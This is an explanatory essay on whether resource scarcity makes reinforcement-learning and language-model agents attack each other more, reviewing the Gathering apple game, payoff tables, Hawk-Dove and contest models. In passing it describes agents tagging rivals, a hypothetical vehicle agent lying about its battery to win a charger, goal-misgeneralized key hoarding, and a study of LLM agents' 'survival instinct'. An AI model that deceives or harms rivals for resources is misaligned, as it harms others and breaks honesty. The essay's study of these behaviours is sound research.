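# Does Scarcity Make Learned Agents More Prone to Conflict Than Abundance Does?

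## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A learned agent is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Some learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Others are language models, which developers train mostly on text and then give tools or a role in a simulated world. When several agents draw on the same resource, they may share it peacefully, crowd it, or attack each other.

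The claim, stated so that an experiment could refute it, is that with all else held fixed, learned agents trained or placed in a poorer environment attack each other more than agents in a richer one. It goes back to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), in which two agents in a small apple-gathering game fired at each other more often when apples grew back slowly. The team worked at the AI company DeepMind, whose announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, suggested that such models might help people understand the economy, traffic and the ecological health of the planet. The claim remains in dispute, partly because two agents in a simple game are limited evidence for such broad uses, and partly because scholars of human conflict still disagree about whether shortage causes it.

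### Reward, policy and discounting

In reinforcement learning, at each time step an agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and gets back a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the observation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more frequent. The agent has to try actions to find out which ones work, so it can discover attacking a rival without being shown how.

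What the agent learns to maximise is a total over time, and in most set-ups later rewards count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the coming rewards, the total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the default in the apple game, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. With γ at 0.9 it is worth less than a ten-thousandth. Discounting matters here because an attack seldom pays on the spot. In the apple game, hitting a rival earned no points at all. Whatever the attacker gained came later, in apples that the rival was not there to take, and if discounting shrinks those apples to nothing, training has no reason to favour the attack.

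### The social dilemma

What one agent earns from a shared resource depends on what the others do. Game theorists reduce such situations to a table with two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe it: R, the reward when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. These are the numbers that Leibo and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known case, with each cell showing what the first player gets:

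| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **First player defects** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Formally, mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). The table meets these conditions, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. Defecting must also be better than cooperating in at least one of two cases, either when the other party cooperates (T > R, called greed) or when the other party defects (P > S, called fear).

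The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed and fear. Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) has greed without fear, because defecting against a defector gives the lowest payoff. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1) has fear without greed. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines both terms strictly as differences between payoffs, not as feelings. For two apple-gatherers, greed is the extra harvest from removing a peaceful rival, and fear is the harvest an agent saves by fighting back when the rival attacks. One way the claim could be true is if a smaller supply widens one of these differences.

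A round of the apple game, however, lasts 1,000 steps, and no single step amounts to cooperation or defection. Leibo and colleagues propose applying these labels to whole policies. An experimenter picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and sets a lower and an upper threshold. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. R, P, S and T are then the discounted totals that pairs of these policies earn against each other.

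### What "poorer" can mean

*Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (Homer-Dixon, 1994) describes three causes of scarcity in renewable resources such as farmland and fresh water. Depletion lowers the total supply, population growth lowers the supply per person, and unequal distribution gives some groups a large share and leaves the rest short. In an experiment with learned agents, a researcher can vary each on its own by removing apples, adding agents, or fencing off half the orchard for one agent. The apple experiment always had two agents and varied only how fast apples grew back, so total supply and supply per agent fell together and the result cannot separate their effects.

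Supply can also be unpredictable. Ember and Ember (1992), in *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War*, compared many societies and found that a history of unpredictable natural disasters strongly predicted more war. They suggest that people may have gone to war to take resources as protection against the next disaster. This evidence is about people, so for learned agents it only suggests another variable to test. Average supply can hide this unpredictability. An orchard that yields plenty on most days and nothing on some can have a high average, and would be counted as abundant in an experiment that reports only averages.

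Only one party at a time can hold an exclusive resource, such as a territory, a lock on a file, or a network port (a numbered address on a computer that one program normally occupies). Two programs that need the same port compete for it no matter how much free memory the machine has. If they fight when memory is plentiful, a careless reader could take it as proof that abundance causes conflict.

Abundance should also be defined strictly, as enough of a resource that one agent's use does not reduce what another can get. The apple game meets this definition when apples regrow faster than an agent can pick them. In another experiment, the "rich" condition may only be less scarce than the "poor" one, without being abundant in this sense.

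Homer-Dixon adds that scarcity is partly subjective, since it depends on preferences and beliefs as well as physical limits. In reinforcement learning, the reward partly determines whether a supply is scarce. An agent that earns a point for every apple is short of apples at any supply it can exhaust, while an agent whose reward stops at ten apples is short only when it can't get ten. Language models differ in this respect too. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put models into a simulated world where they gather energy. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had energy to spare, while agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring.

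### What counts as conflict

In this test, conflict means an action that removes, damages or blocks a rival. Merely taking more of the resource does not count. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, defines conflict far more broadly, as any outcome among parties with partly overlapping interests that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This includes both warfare and the depletion of a common natural resource. The survey acknowledges that other writers use the term more narrowly. Its definition suits a survey of failures but not this test, because agents that emptied a small lake of fish without ever touching each other would count as evidence that scarcity makes agents attack.

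Overload, meaning total demand above capacity, is easy to mistake for conflict. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly choose whether to try for a resource or hold back, without knowing how many it could serve. When it could serve only one, the most elaborate population (different models, able to adapt and to form groups) overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. The experiment measured crowding, since the game contained no action that could harm another agent, although the abstract suggests fighting when it asks whether such agents will "descend into tribal chaos".

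Overharvesting is another distinct behaviour, in which users take a common-pool resource faster than it renews itself. A common-pool resource is a shared stock that is hard to fence off and that each user's harvest depletes. Attacks can rise while overharvesting falls, and vice versa. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents could both pick apples and "tag" each other out of the game for a while. Tagging broke out when apples were very scarce, and it left fewer agents harvesting, which let the stock recover. With tagging switched off, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. A single "conflict score" that added the two behaviours would have hidden this effect.

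Deception means giving a rival false information to gain an advantage. It counts as conflict only when it blocks the rival, and it is better measured separately.

### Ten agents and six charging points

Suppose ten delivery vehicles, each run by a learned agent, share a depot with six charging points. Whether charging is scarce depends on more than these two numbers. If each vehicle needs an hour of charging in every two, average demand is five points, so six are enough. If all ten return at six o'clock and each needs a full hour of charging before leaving at seven, four go without. If the power fails without warning on some evenings, the six points are enough only on the other evenings. If two favoured vehicles have four of the points to themselves, the other eight must share two. And if every vehicle needs the one fast charger, adding slow ones doesn't relieve the shortage.

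Johnson measures scarcity as capacity divided by the number of agents, which is 0.6 at the depot. In his experiments, more sophisticated populations typically overloaded the resource more when this ratio was below about 0.5, and less when it was above. By this measure, the depot is just on the abundant side, even on the evening when four vehicles cannot charge.

Overload does not have to rise as supply falls, either. In Johnson's simplest population, each agent independently tries for the resource with a probability equal to the supply per agent. With ten agents and a depot of six points, each agent tries with probability 0.6, and more than six try in about 38% of rounds. With three points, each tries with probability 0.3, and more than three try in about 35% of rounds. Overload becomes slightly rarer even though supply has halved, because the rule halves average demand as well.

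In one evening's log, seven vehicles try to plug in at once, and one gets in first by overstating how flat its battery is. Together they drain the depot's storage battery so far that it cannot recover by morning. No vehicle unplugs another. The log therefore contains one overload, one deception, one case of overharvesting and no plain attack, though the false report is a borderline attack if it kept another vehicle off a point. Suppose the managers then add four slow points, raising supply per agent from 0.6 to 1, and two vehicles begin unplugging each other at the fast charger. The extra supply would seem to reduce conflict if we counted overloads but increase it if we counted attacks.

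### Learning under scarcity and meeting it later

The phrase "trained or placed" in the claim covers two different experiments. In one, agents learn in a world with scarce resources, so the shortage shapes their policy. In the other, agents face a shortage after training has ended, so they can respond only in ways their policy already contains.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents at a given level of supply and counted their attacks at that same level. Experiments with language models usually work the other way, since developers have finished training the model before it meets the resource. *The Energy Society* (2026), for example, cut the jobs on offer to five language-model agents from 12 per round to 6. Two of the five went after more hard jobs than before and handled them better. (Six jobs for five agents is also still more than one each, so this was a fall in total supply that left supply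 per agent above one.)

An agent can keep habits it learned at one level of supply after the supply changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each opening used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless, and it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The agent was alone in the maze, so the result concerns hoarding. It doesn't show whether a habit of attacking would persist in the same way, though nothing obvious rules that out.

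Habits of this kind are hard to spot in the environment where they were learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and compares two goals, one that values only chests and one that also values keys for their own sake. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but to different behaviour in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. Likewise, two populations that attack equally often when resources are scarce might behave quite differently when resources are abundant.

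A clean test would be to train some agents in a world where resources are scarce and others where they are abundant, switch learning off, and run both groups in both worlds. Scarcity acts through learning if attack rates depend on the world the agents were trained in, and through what they observe at the time if attack rates depend on the world they are currently in. Attack rates could also depend on both.

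An agent's training partners can also affect how aggressive it becomes. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a set of tests for groups of agents. In one scenario, some agents that had received no special reward for attacking became fairly aggressive after training beside agents that had received one. A test of scarcity that holds all else fixed should therefore hold the partners fixed too, but this is awkward because scarcity may also change the partners.

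### The order of the steps

Someone judging the claim would do well to take the steps in this order:

1. Fix which kind of scarcity and which kind of conflict are in question, and whether the agents learn under the shortage or only meet it.
2. Read the original experiment for what it varied and what it counted.
3. Work out from the payoffs when attacking should pay at all, and at what level of supply it should stop paying.
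4. Look at cases where the agents' own harvesting creates the shortage, since there supply is a result of behaviour as well as a cause.
5. Repeat the test on other learned agents, language models in particular.
6. Set the results beside the evidence on human conflict, as a comparison and never as proof about machines.
7. Check whether the way of measuring attacks could have produced the result by itself.
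8. Ask whether rules about who may use what would have kept the peace at the same level of supply.
9. Only then apply the claim to AI agents that compete for real memory, file locks and ports.

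## The apple-gathering experiment behind the claim

Leibo and colleagues call their apple game Gathering. Two agents move around a small grid where apples appear as green squares. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. At each step an agent can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is tagged, which removes it from the game for a fixed number of steps. Tagging earns no points, so its only benefit is that the remaining agent has the apples to itself while the other is gone.

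Each agent sees a coloured picture of the grid covering 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side, with itself in blue and its rival in red. It chooses each action based only on the current picture.

### How the agents learned

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the picture and puts out one number for each of the eight actions. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates the discounted total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training then corrects the estimates in the light of what happened:

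Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the situation it ended up in, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there, and α sets how far each correction goes. The part in brackets is the difference between the network's previous estimate and a new one based on the reward and the situation that followed.

Under this rule, firing can become attractive even though it earns nothing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network's estimate for standing among the apples is 12 points with the rival nearby and 20 points without it. The second hit, which knocks the rival out, brings r = 0 but leads to the situation worth 20, so the rule moves the estimate for that shot towards 0.99 × 20, or 19.8. Once the second hit has a high value, the first hit and turning to face the rival gain value too, because they make the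 second hit possible.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. At the start of training, the agents chose among their eight actions at random, so they fired about once every eight steps. By the end, they still took a random action one time in ten. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the agents learned from a store of their most recent 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes. Training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. Neither agent modeled how the other was learning, and each treated its rival as a changing part of the environment.

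### Two causes, only one of them scarcity

The team varied how long an apple takes to grow back, which sets the supply, and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game. They trained agents under different combinations of the two and measured aggressiveness as the number of beam shots divided by the number of steps with both agents in play. With long removals, a raw count of shots would make the agents look more peaceful than they are, because a tagged agent can't fire and the survivor has nobody to fire at. The measure counts hits and misses equally.

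Agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removals were long, and less often when apples grew back quickly or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", which is confusing because a longer removal increases the winner's gain as well as the loser's loss. The winner gets more time alone with the apples, which is its entire payoff for shooting. Taken literally, the name would wrongly suggest that agents fight more as fighting becomes less worthwhile.

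So scarcity is one of two causes of the finding. It's hard to tell how much each contributes, partly because Leibo and colleagues aren't consistent about whether both are needed. In the main text they report high aggression with "low abundance or high conflict-cost", which suggests that scarcity can be enough by itself. But in the caption to the graph they attribute it to environments that "combine" scarcity with the possibility of costly action, which suggests that scarcity also needs a weapon that keeps the rival away for long enough.

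DeepMind's announcement described how tagging increases "as the number of apples is reduced" but did not mention that the length of the removal had any effect. Strictly, the experiment slowed the apples' regrowth, which reduces supply over time. Leibo and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the paper that conflict "may emerge" from competition for scarce resources and is "less likely" when they are plentiful. They did not present the scarcity finding as their main result, which concerned the payoffs behind the behaviour.

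### Turning policies into payoff tables

To determine what kind of dilemma the agents faced, the team needed values for R, P, S and T, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting, so they had to decide which policies counted as cooperative. Their formal definition sorts policies by how often they attack, but their analysis sorted them by where the agents had trained. Policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals served as the cooperators, and policies from worlds with scarce apples and long removals served as the defectors.

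The team then drew two pairs of policies, each with one cooperator and one defector, and matched them against each other for one episode of Gathering. They entered the scores from each kind of pairing in the matching cell of the payoff table. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, for every combination of regrowth time and removal time.

Some combinations produced no social dilemma. Most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. The fear arises because an agent under attack does better by fighting back than by ignoring the fight and picking what it can. Two attackers tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an attacker never does.

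The tables are more informative about the agents' incentives than about scarcity. The defectors came from worlds with both scarce apples and long removals, so the label "defector" combines the effects of the two. The team also plotted each game by the size of its greed and fear, but coloured the points by type of dilemma, so the plot doesn't show whether a smaller supply of apples increases either one, which matters most for the claim.

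The team also missed a chance to test whether firing was a learned habit or a response to the shortage at hand. To fill in the tables, they had to run policies at levels of supply the policies had not trained at, which is most of what that test requires. But they reported only the scores from these matches, not how often the transplanted policies fired, so the published results don't show whether agents trained with plentiful apples stayed peaceful when apples ran short.

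### Patience, experience and network size

In a further experiment that varied the agents themselves, those with a higher discount factor attacked more readily. Leibo and colleagues attributed this to the delay before an attack benefits the attacker.

The one exception was that even the patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. The claim is most secure under this strict form of abundance because the result follows from the rules of the game. If an attack never brings extra apples, training has nothing to reinforce. We can infer much less from it about conditions between this extreme and severe shortage, where whether an attack gains an agent apples overall depends on the quantities involved.

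Agents that learned from a store of their last million steps attacked less than agents that learned from their last 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a longer record of the rival's behaviour helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming, and that attacking a rival that dodges well mostly wastes time. This is plausible, but they report no separate measurement of dodging to support it.

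Agents with larger networks attacked more, and according to DeepMind's summary they did so at every level of apple supply. Leibo and colleagues explain that attacking is a harder skill than gathering. An agent can gather apples while paying almost no attention to the other player, but to tag that player it has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice. If this explanation is right, the smaller networks were peaceful partly because they were bad at attacking, and tests for aggression in weak agents may not predict how stronger ones behave.

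### Wolfpack and the limits of the network result

The same paper contains a second game in which network size had the opposite effect. In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. (The premise is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers.) Cooperating means hunting together, and defecting means hunting alone.

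The team varied the bonus for a joint capture and the distance within which a wolf counts as present. Raising either one led to more joint captures. The agents learned to cooperate either by meeting up before hunting together or by having one find the prey and wait for the other. The payoff tables varied more than in Gathering and included examples of Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

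| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Fewer | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

In Wolfpack, cooperation is the harder skill, because the wolves have to coordinate, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner. In both games, then, larger networks did more of whatever was harder to carry out. Leibo and colleagues reasonably emphasize this contrast. Payoff tables can make Gathering and Wolfpack look like the same Prisoner's Dilemma, even though larger networks increase defection in Gathering and reduce it in Wolfpack.

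Wolfpack does not directly test whether scarcity causes conflict, because the wolves never harm each other and the team did not vary the number of prey. But it does rule out a broader conclusion that readers might draw from the Gathering result, that more capable agents are more aggressive in general.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies deep Q-learners, but in a different social dilemma and with all the agents sharing one network. When the agents explored little, they cooperated more if their network was larger, as in Wolfpack, or if it had a larger store of experience, as in both of the 2017 games. With enough random exploration, cooperation fell to a similarly low level regardless of network size. A larger store of experience has therefore increased cooperation in three games, while the effect of network size depends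 on the game.

### What the design leaves out

Gathering is about as simple as a contest over resources can be. It has only two agents, so one that removes its rival gets every apple the rival would have picked. A third agent would share that gain without having to aim, which might well weaken the incentive to attack. The agents can't communicate, so they can't threaten, warn or strike a deal. Neither has a patch of its own under the rules, and neither can leave to gather apples elsewhere.

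The agents also lack memory. They act only on what they can see at the moment, so they have no record of whether a rival left them alone for the last hundred steps. They therefore can't keep a truce that depends on the other side keeping it, which is how many theorists expect self-interested players to cooperate. The game also leaves little room for escalation, because its only weapon always has the same strength.

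Every apple comes back after the same number of steps, so the experiment didn't test unpredictable supply. The team also used only one kind of map and one learning algorithm. Other algorithms may explore differently, or may be better or worse at learning to aim, and either difference could change the level of supply at which attacks begin.

Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", without conscious deliberation, because deep Q-networks belong to a family of algorithms that researchers regard as a leading theory of how animals form habits. DeepMind's announcement went further and presented the trained agents as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The habit interpretation of these two small networks is much easier to defend.

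### Later versions of the game

No later study appears to have repeated the sweep, which would mean training agents at a range of regrowth times with the removal time fixed and comparing how often they attack. Researchers have reused Gathering many times, but they have kept the supply fixed, changed the rules or moved on to other games.

Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, used a related survival game in which many agents share limited food and can either rush to eat it or monopolise it by killing others. Killing itself earns points in this game, unlike tagging in Gathering, so killing could increase without a shortage of food.

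Some later games called Gathering differ substantially from the original. In the version in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. The same rule appears in the larger commons game of *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, where the agents' own harvesting can cause the shortage. The 2021 version also fixes a problem in the earlier code, which let two agents tag each other out in the same step. Some agents learned to do this repeatedly, so that neither collected anything. A small detail of the rules had produced this behavior, which might look like relentless hostility.

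In a student project, *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) rebuilt the original two-player game with a different algorithm. They used a single level of apple supply, and one hit was enough to remove a rival. Six years after the original experiment, they knew of no earlier public version of the code. They also describe a long regrowth time as abundance, when it means scarcity. The mistake is easy to make because Leibo and colleagues label that variable "abundance" in one caption and "scarcity" in another.

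The most interesting recent version holds the apple supply constant and produces both conflict and peace. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, put ten agents on a map with about 120 apple spots and set both the regrowth time and the removal time at 25 steps. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote a program that all ten agents ran, then revised it three times based on the results, so the agents did not learn by trial and error. In one condition, the model received only the average reward. In the other, it also received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, although its instructions were still to maximise reward.

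Gallego then examined some of the programs. One written with reward alone as feedback divided the map into strips but also contained a combat system. Its agents took any shot that would remove a rival, chased wounded rivals up to eight squares away, and fired at anyone within two squares. Another, written with the extra scores, divided the map by walking distance, giving each agent the squares it could reach first, and its agents never fired.

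Apples were not abundant in this game. If 120 spots each yield an apple every 25 steps, the map produces at most about 4.8 apples per step for ten agents. Gemini's programs collected about 4.6 per step on average in both conditions, which is nearly all of the supply. The agents could evidently stay peaceful even though each apple one of them took left fewer for the rest. However, since every agent ran the same program and the goal was the average reward, shooting a rival could only lower the score that the model had to raise. A self-interested agent would have had more to gain from attacking, so this result is weak evidence against the claim, though it does show that the feedback used to develop a policy can matter when supply is fixed.

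The standard test suites do not include Gathering. The apple games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* are about restraint in harvesting and cleaning a river so that fruit can grow. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine environments, mostly derived from Melting Pot, and none is the two-player apple game. Agents can still zap each other in some of these environments, but the suite's measure for its harvest games is the number of apples left on the map, which indicates little about attacks. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) places language-model agents in altered versions of the river and harvest games. It varies how fast apples grow back, but the rate is a hidden rule for the agents to discover, drawn at random along with many others, rather than changed in steps from scarce to abundant.

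Repeating the experiment would no longer take much computing time. SocialJax can run a billion steps of a simple two-player game within three hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, a training run as long as the original would take about seven minutes, and testing a hundred combinations of regrowth time and removal time would take about twelve hours.

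## Working out when fighting pays

Simple arithmetic can show the levels of supply at which an attack should start and stop benefiting the attacker. Depending on the assumptions, a falling supply can make attacks more common, make them rarer, or do first one and then the other.

### Two harvesters

This illustrative model uses made-up numbers and is loosely based on Gathering. Two agents share an orchard that yields r apples per step. Each agent can pick at most h apples per step, and unpicked apples do not accumulate. When neither attacks, each gets r/2 apples per step, or h if that is smaller. To remove its rival, an agent spends c steps aiming, during which it picks nothing. The rival is then gone for T steps while the attacker picks alone. For now, only one agent ever shoots.

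An attack takes up T + c steps in all, so it pays if T steps of picking alone yield more than T + c steps of sharing. When r lies between h and 2h, two agents can pick the whole supply but one can't, and the condition is

hT > (r/2)(T + c), which means r < 2hT/(T + c).

With h = 0.5, T = 25 and c = 5, the limit is about 0.83 apples per step. Above it, removing the rival gains the attacker too few apples to make up for the time spent aiming. Lengthening the removal to 100 steps raises the limit to 0.95, which fits the finding that agents in Gathering fired more when removals were long.

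When r is below h, a lone agent picks everything, and the condition becomes rT > (r/2)(T + c), which simplifies to T > c because r cancels. A lower supply reduces the gain from attacking and the harvest lost by aiming in the same proportion, so attacking is worthwhile at every supply below 0.83. This is the simplest form of the claim, and it suits a game like Gathering, where a shot takes only time.

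Now suppose each attack also costs a fixed k apples, perhaps for energy or repairs. Attacking then pays only when

2k/(T − c) < r < 2(hT − k)/(T + c).

With k = 1, attacking gains an agent extra apples when r is between 0.1 and about 0.77. The gain is largest, at 4 apples, when r = 0.5, which is exactly the supply that one agent can pick alone. At r = 0.2 and r = 0.7, the gain is only one apple. An experimenter who compared supplies of 0.05 and 0.5 would conclude that more apples cause fighting, while one who compared 0.5 and 1 would conclude that more apples reduce it.

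Patience matters here as it did in Gathering. Without the fixed cost, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the upper limit only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. A factor of 0.9 lowers it to 0.57, and at 0.8 attacking is never worthwhile.

The picture changes again if both agents can shoot. Suppose that when both attack, each is equally likely to hit first and both pay the fixed cost. An agent that stays peaceful under attack picks alone for the five steps while its rival aims, then gets nothing for 25. These are an agent's apples over the 30 steps:

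| Supply per step | Both peaceful | Attacks a peaceful rival | Both attack | Peaceful under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 11.5 | 5.25 | 2.5 |

At 0.05, agents have no reason to attack. At 0.5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed of 4 apples and fear of 2.75. At 1, greed disappears but fear is still 2.75, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. In this model, therefore, peaceful agents stay peaceful when apples are plentiful, but a plentiful supply may not end a fight that began when apples were short.

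Adding agents is another way to make apples scarce, and it can have the opposite effect to removing apples. With n harvesters, removing one rival leaves n − 1 to share the gain, and an attack pays only if T > (n − 1)c. With the numbers above and no fixed cost, it pays for up to five harvesters. With six it only breaks even, and with more it loses at every level of supply. (This assumes one removal at a time. An attacker quick enough to knock out all five rivals in a row could still come out ahead.)

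### Hawks and doves

The harvester model has an attacker that always hits. Biologists' standard model of animal contests, the Hawk-Dove game, adds the risk of injury. In the version that Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe, two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured, at a cost of D. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. The payoffs to the animal on the left are:

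| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − D)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

The mix is stable when both types do equally well. If P is the share of hawks, that means

P(V − D)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2,

which gives P = V/D. With an injury cost of 10, a prize of 2 gives 20% hawks and a prize of 6 gives 60%. A fight needs two hawks, so the share of meetings that end in one rises from 4% to 36%. If the prize is worth more than the injury costs, every animal escalates. This is the prize effect, and it runs against the claim, since the richer resource attracts more fighting.

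Animals are also willing to accept a higher risk of injury for a richer prize. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, each contestant chooses how much risk of serious injury it will accept before backing down, up to 50%. If injury again subtracts 10 from an animal's payoff, their solution implies an average accepted risk of about 17% for a prize of 2 and about 38% for a prize of 6.

However, Maynard Smith and Parker measure V relative to what an animal could expect from retreating and looking elsewhere. Suppose a nesting site is worth 8. If a retreating animal has a 75% chance of finding another, retreat is worth 6 and V is only 2. If the chance drops to 25%, retreat is worth 2 and V rises to 6. The hawks' share then rises from 20% to 60%, this time because sites have become scarce. V rises both when each site gets richer and when sites get harder to find, although the first looks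 like abundance and the second like scarcity.

The amount of fighting also depends on whether the contestants know which of them got there first. If both know, the convention "escalate if you are the owner, retreat if you are not" is stable whenever the harm from injury (D) exceeds the value of the prize (V). Fights then disappear at the same V and D that would otherwise have produced 60% hawks. The reverse convention, in which owners give way, is also stable. Maynard Smith and Parker expect fights to return when the contestants have imperfect information about which of them is the owner.

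Crowding can also reduce the share of hawks. *Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game* (2013) multiplies the value of the prize by (1 − n/K), where n is the population size and K is the most the habitat can hold. As the habitat fills up, a prize yields fewer surviving offspring, but fights remain just as deadly. If the prize is worth two offspring and a hawk has an even chance of dying in a fight with another hawk, the equations give about 67% hawks in a half-full habitat and 18% in one that is nine-tenths full.

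Peace becomes easier to sustain when more than two rivals meet in each contest. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) models groups of N animals competing for a single resource of value R. Doves flee if there is even one hawk, and the hawks then fight among themselves. Doves survive in the population once the harm from injury exceeds R/(N − 1). This threshold falls from the full value of the resource in pairs to a quarter of it in groups of five, because a hawk in a larger group is likely to meet several other hawks. Larger groups have fewer hawks despite having less of the resource per animal. Like the many-harvester case above, this counts against the claim if "scarcity" means less supply per agent.

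### Prize against opportunity cost

Economists usually treat fighting as one of several uses of time and money. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against each other. Those inputs could be lawyers as well as weapons, but the same logic applies to attacks.

In the simplest contest model, two sides put efforts e₁ and e₂ into winning a prize V. Side 1 wins with probability e₁/(e₁ + e₂). Each unit of effort costs w, which is what the side could have earned by working instead, its opportunity cost. Side 1 therefore expects

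V · e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − w·e₁.

The first side adds effort until the gain from one more unit, V·e₂/(e₁ + e₂)², equals the loss from using it, w. The second side does the same, so in equilibrium e₁ = e₂ = V/(4w).

With a prize of 8 and an opportunity cost of 1, each side puts in 2 units of effort. Doubling the prize doubles the effort to 4, and doubling the opportunity cost halves it to 1. If both double, the effort stays at 2. The effect of greater wealth therefore depends mainly on whether it raises the prize or the opportunity cost. In the harvester model, r likewise cancelled out whenever a lone agent could pick the entire supply. When apples are both the prize for fighting and the wage for working, making them scarcer doesn't change the incentive to fight unless something else, such as a limit on picking or a fixed cost of attack, stays the same.

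The model also covers unequal shares. If side 1 can earn 1 per unit of effort elsewhere and side 2 can earn 3, side 1 puts 1.5 units into fighting and side 2 only 0.5. Side 1, which gives up less by fighting, therefore wins three times in four. Total fighting effort is still 2, the same as if both sides could earn 2, so inequality here changes how the fighting is divided but not the total.

Ray and Esteban (2017), in *Conflict and Development*, use this reasoning to question the popular explanation that poverty leads to civil war. People in a poor society lose little by fighting, but they also have less to seize, and we can't tell from a change in average income which effect is larger. They argue that growth is usually uneven, with some of it increasing what there is to seize and some increasing what people would lose by fighting.

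*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models an economy with two industries and a third activity, theft, which needs only labour. Workers move into theft until it pays as well as honest work. The fraction of output stolen then equals the wages the thieves could have earned divided by the economy's total income. If wages and total income both double, the equation still holds with the same number of thieves.

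Suppose instead that an industry using much machinery and few workers becomes more profitable. It expands while the labour-intensive industry shrinks, and together they need fewer workers at the old wage. Wages fall relative to the amount there is to steal, and theft increases, sometimes so much that everyone ends up worse off despite the original gain. Growth in the labour-intensive industry raises wages and has the opposite effect. This result holds only if theft is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole. Ray and Esteban report that violence in Colombia followed this pattern, falling when coffee prices rose and increasing when oil prices rose.

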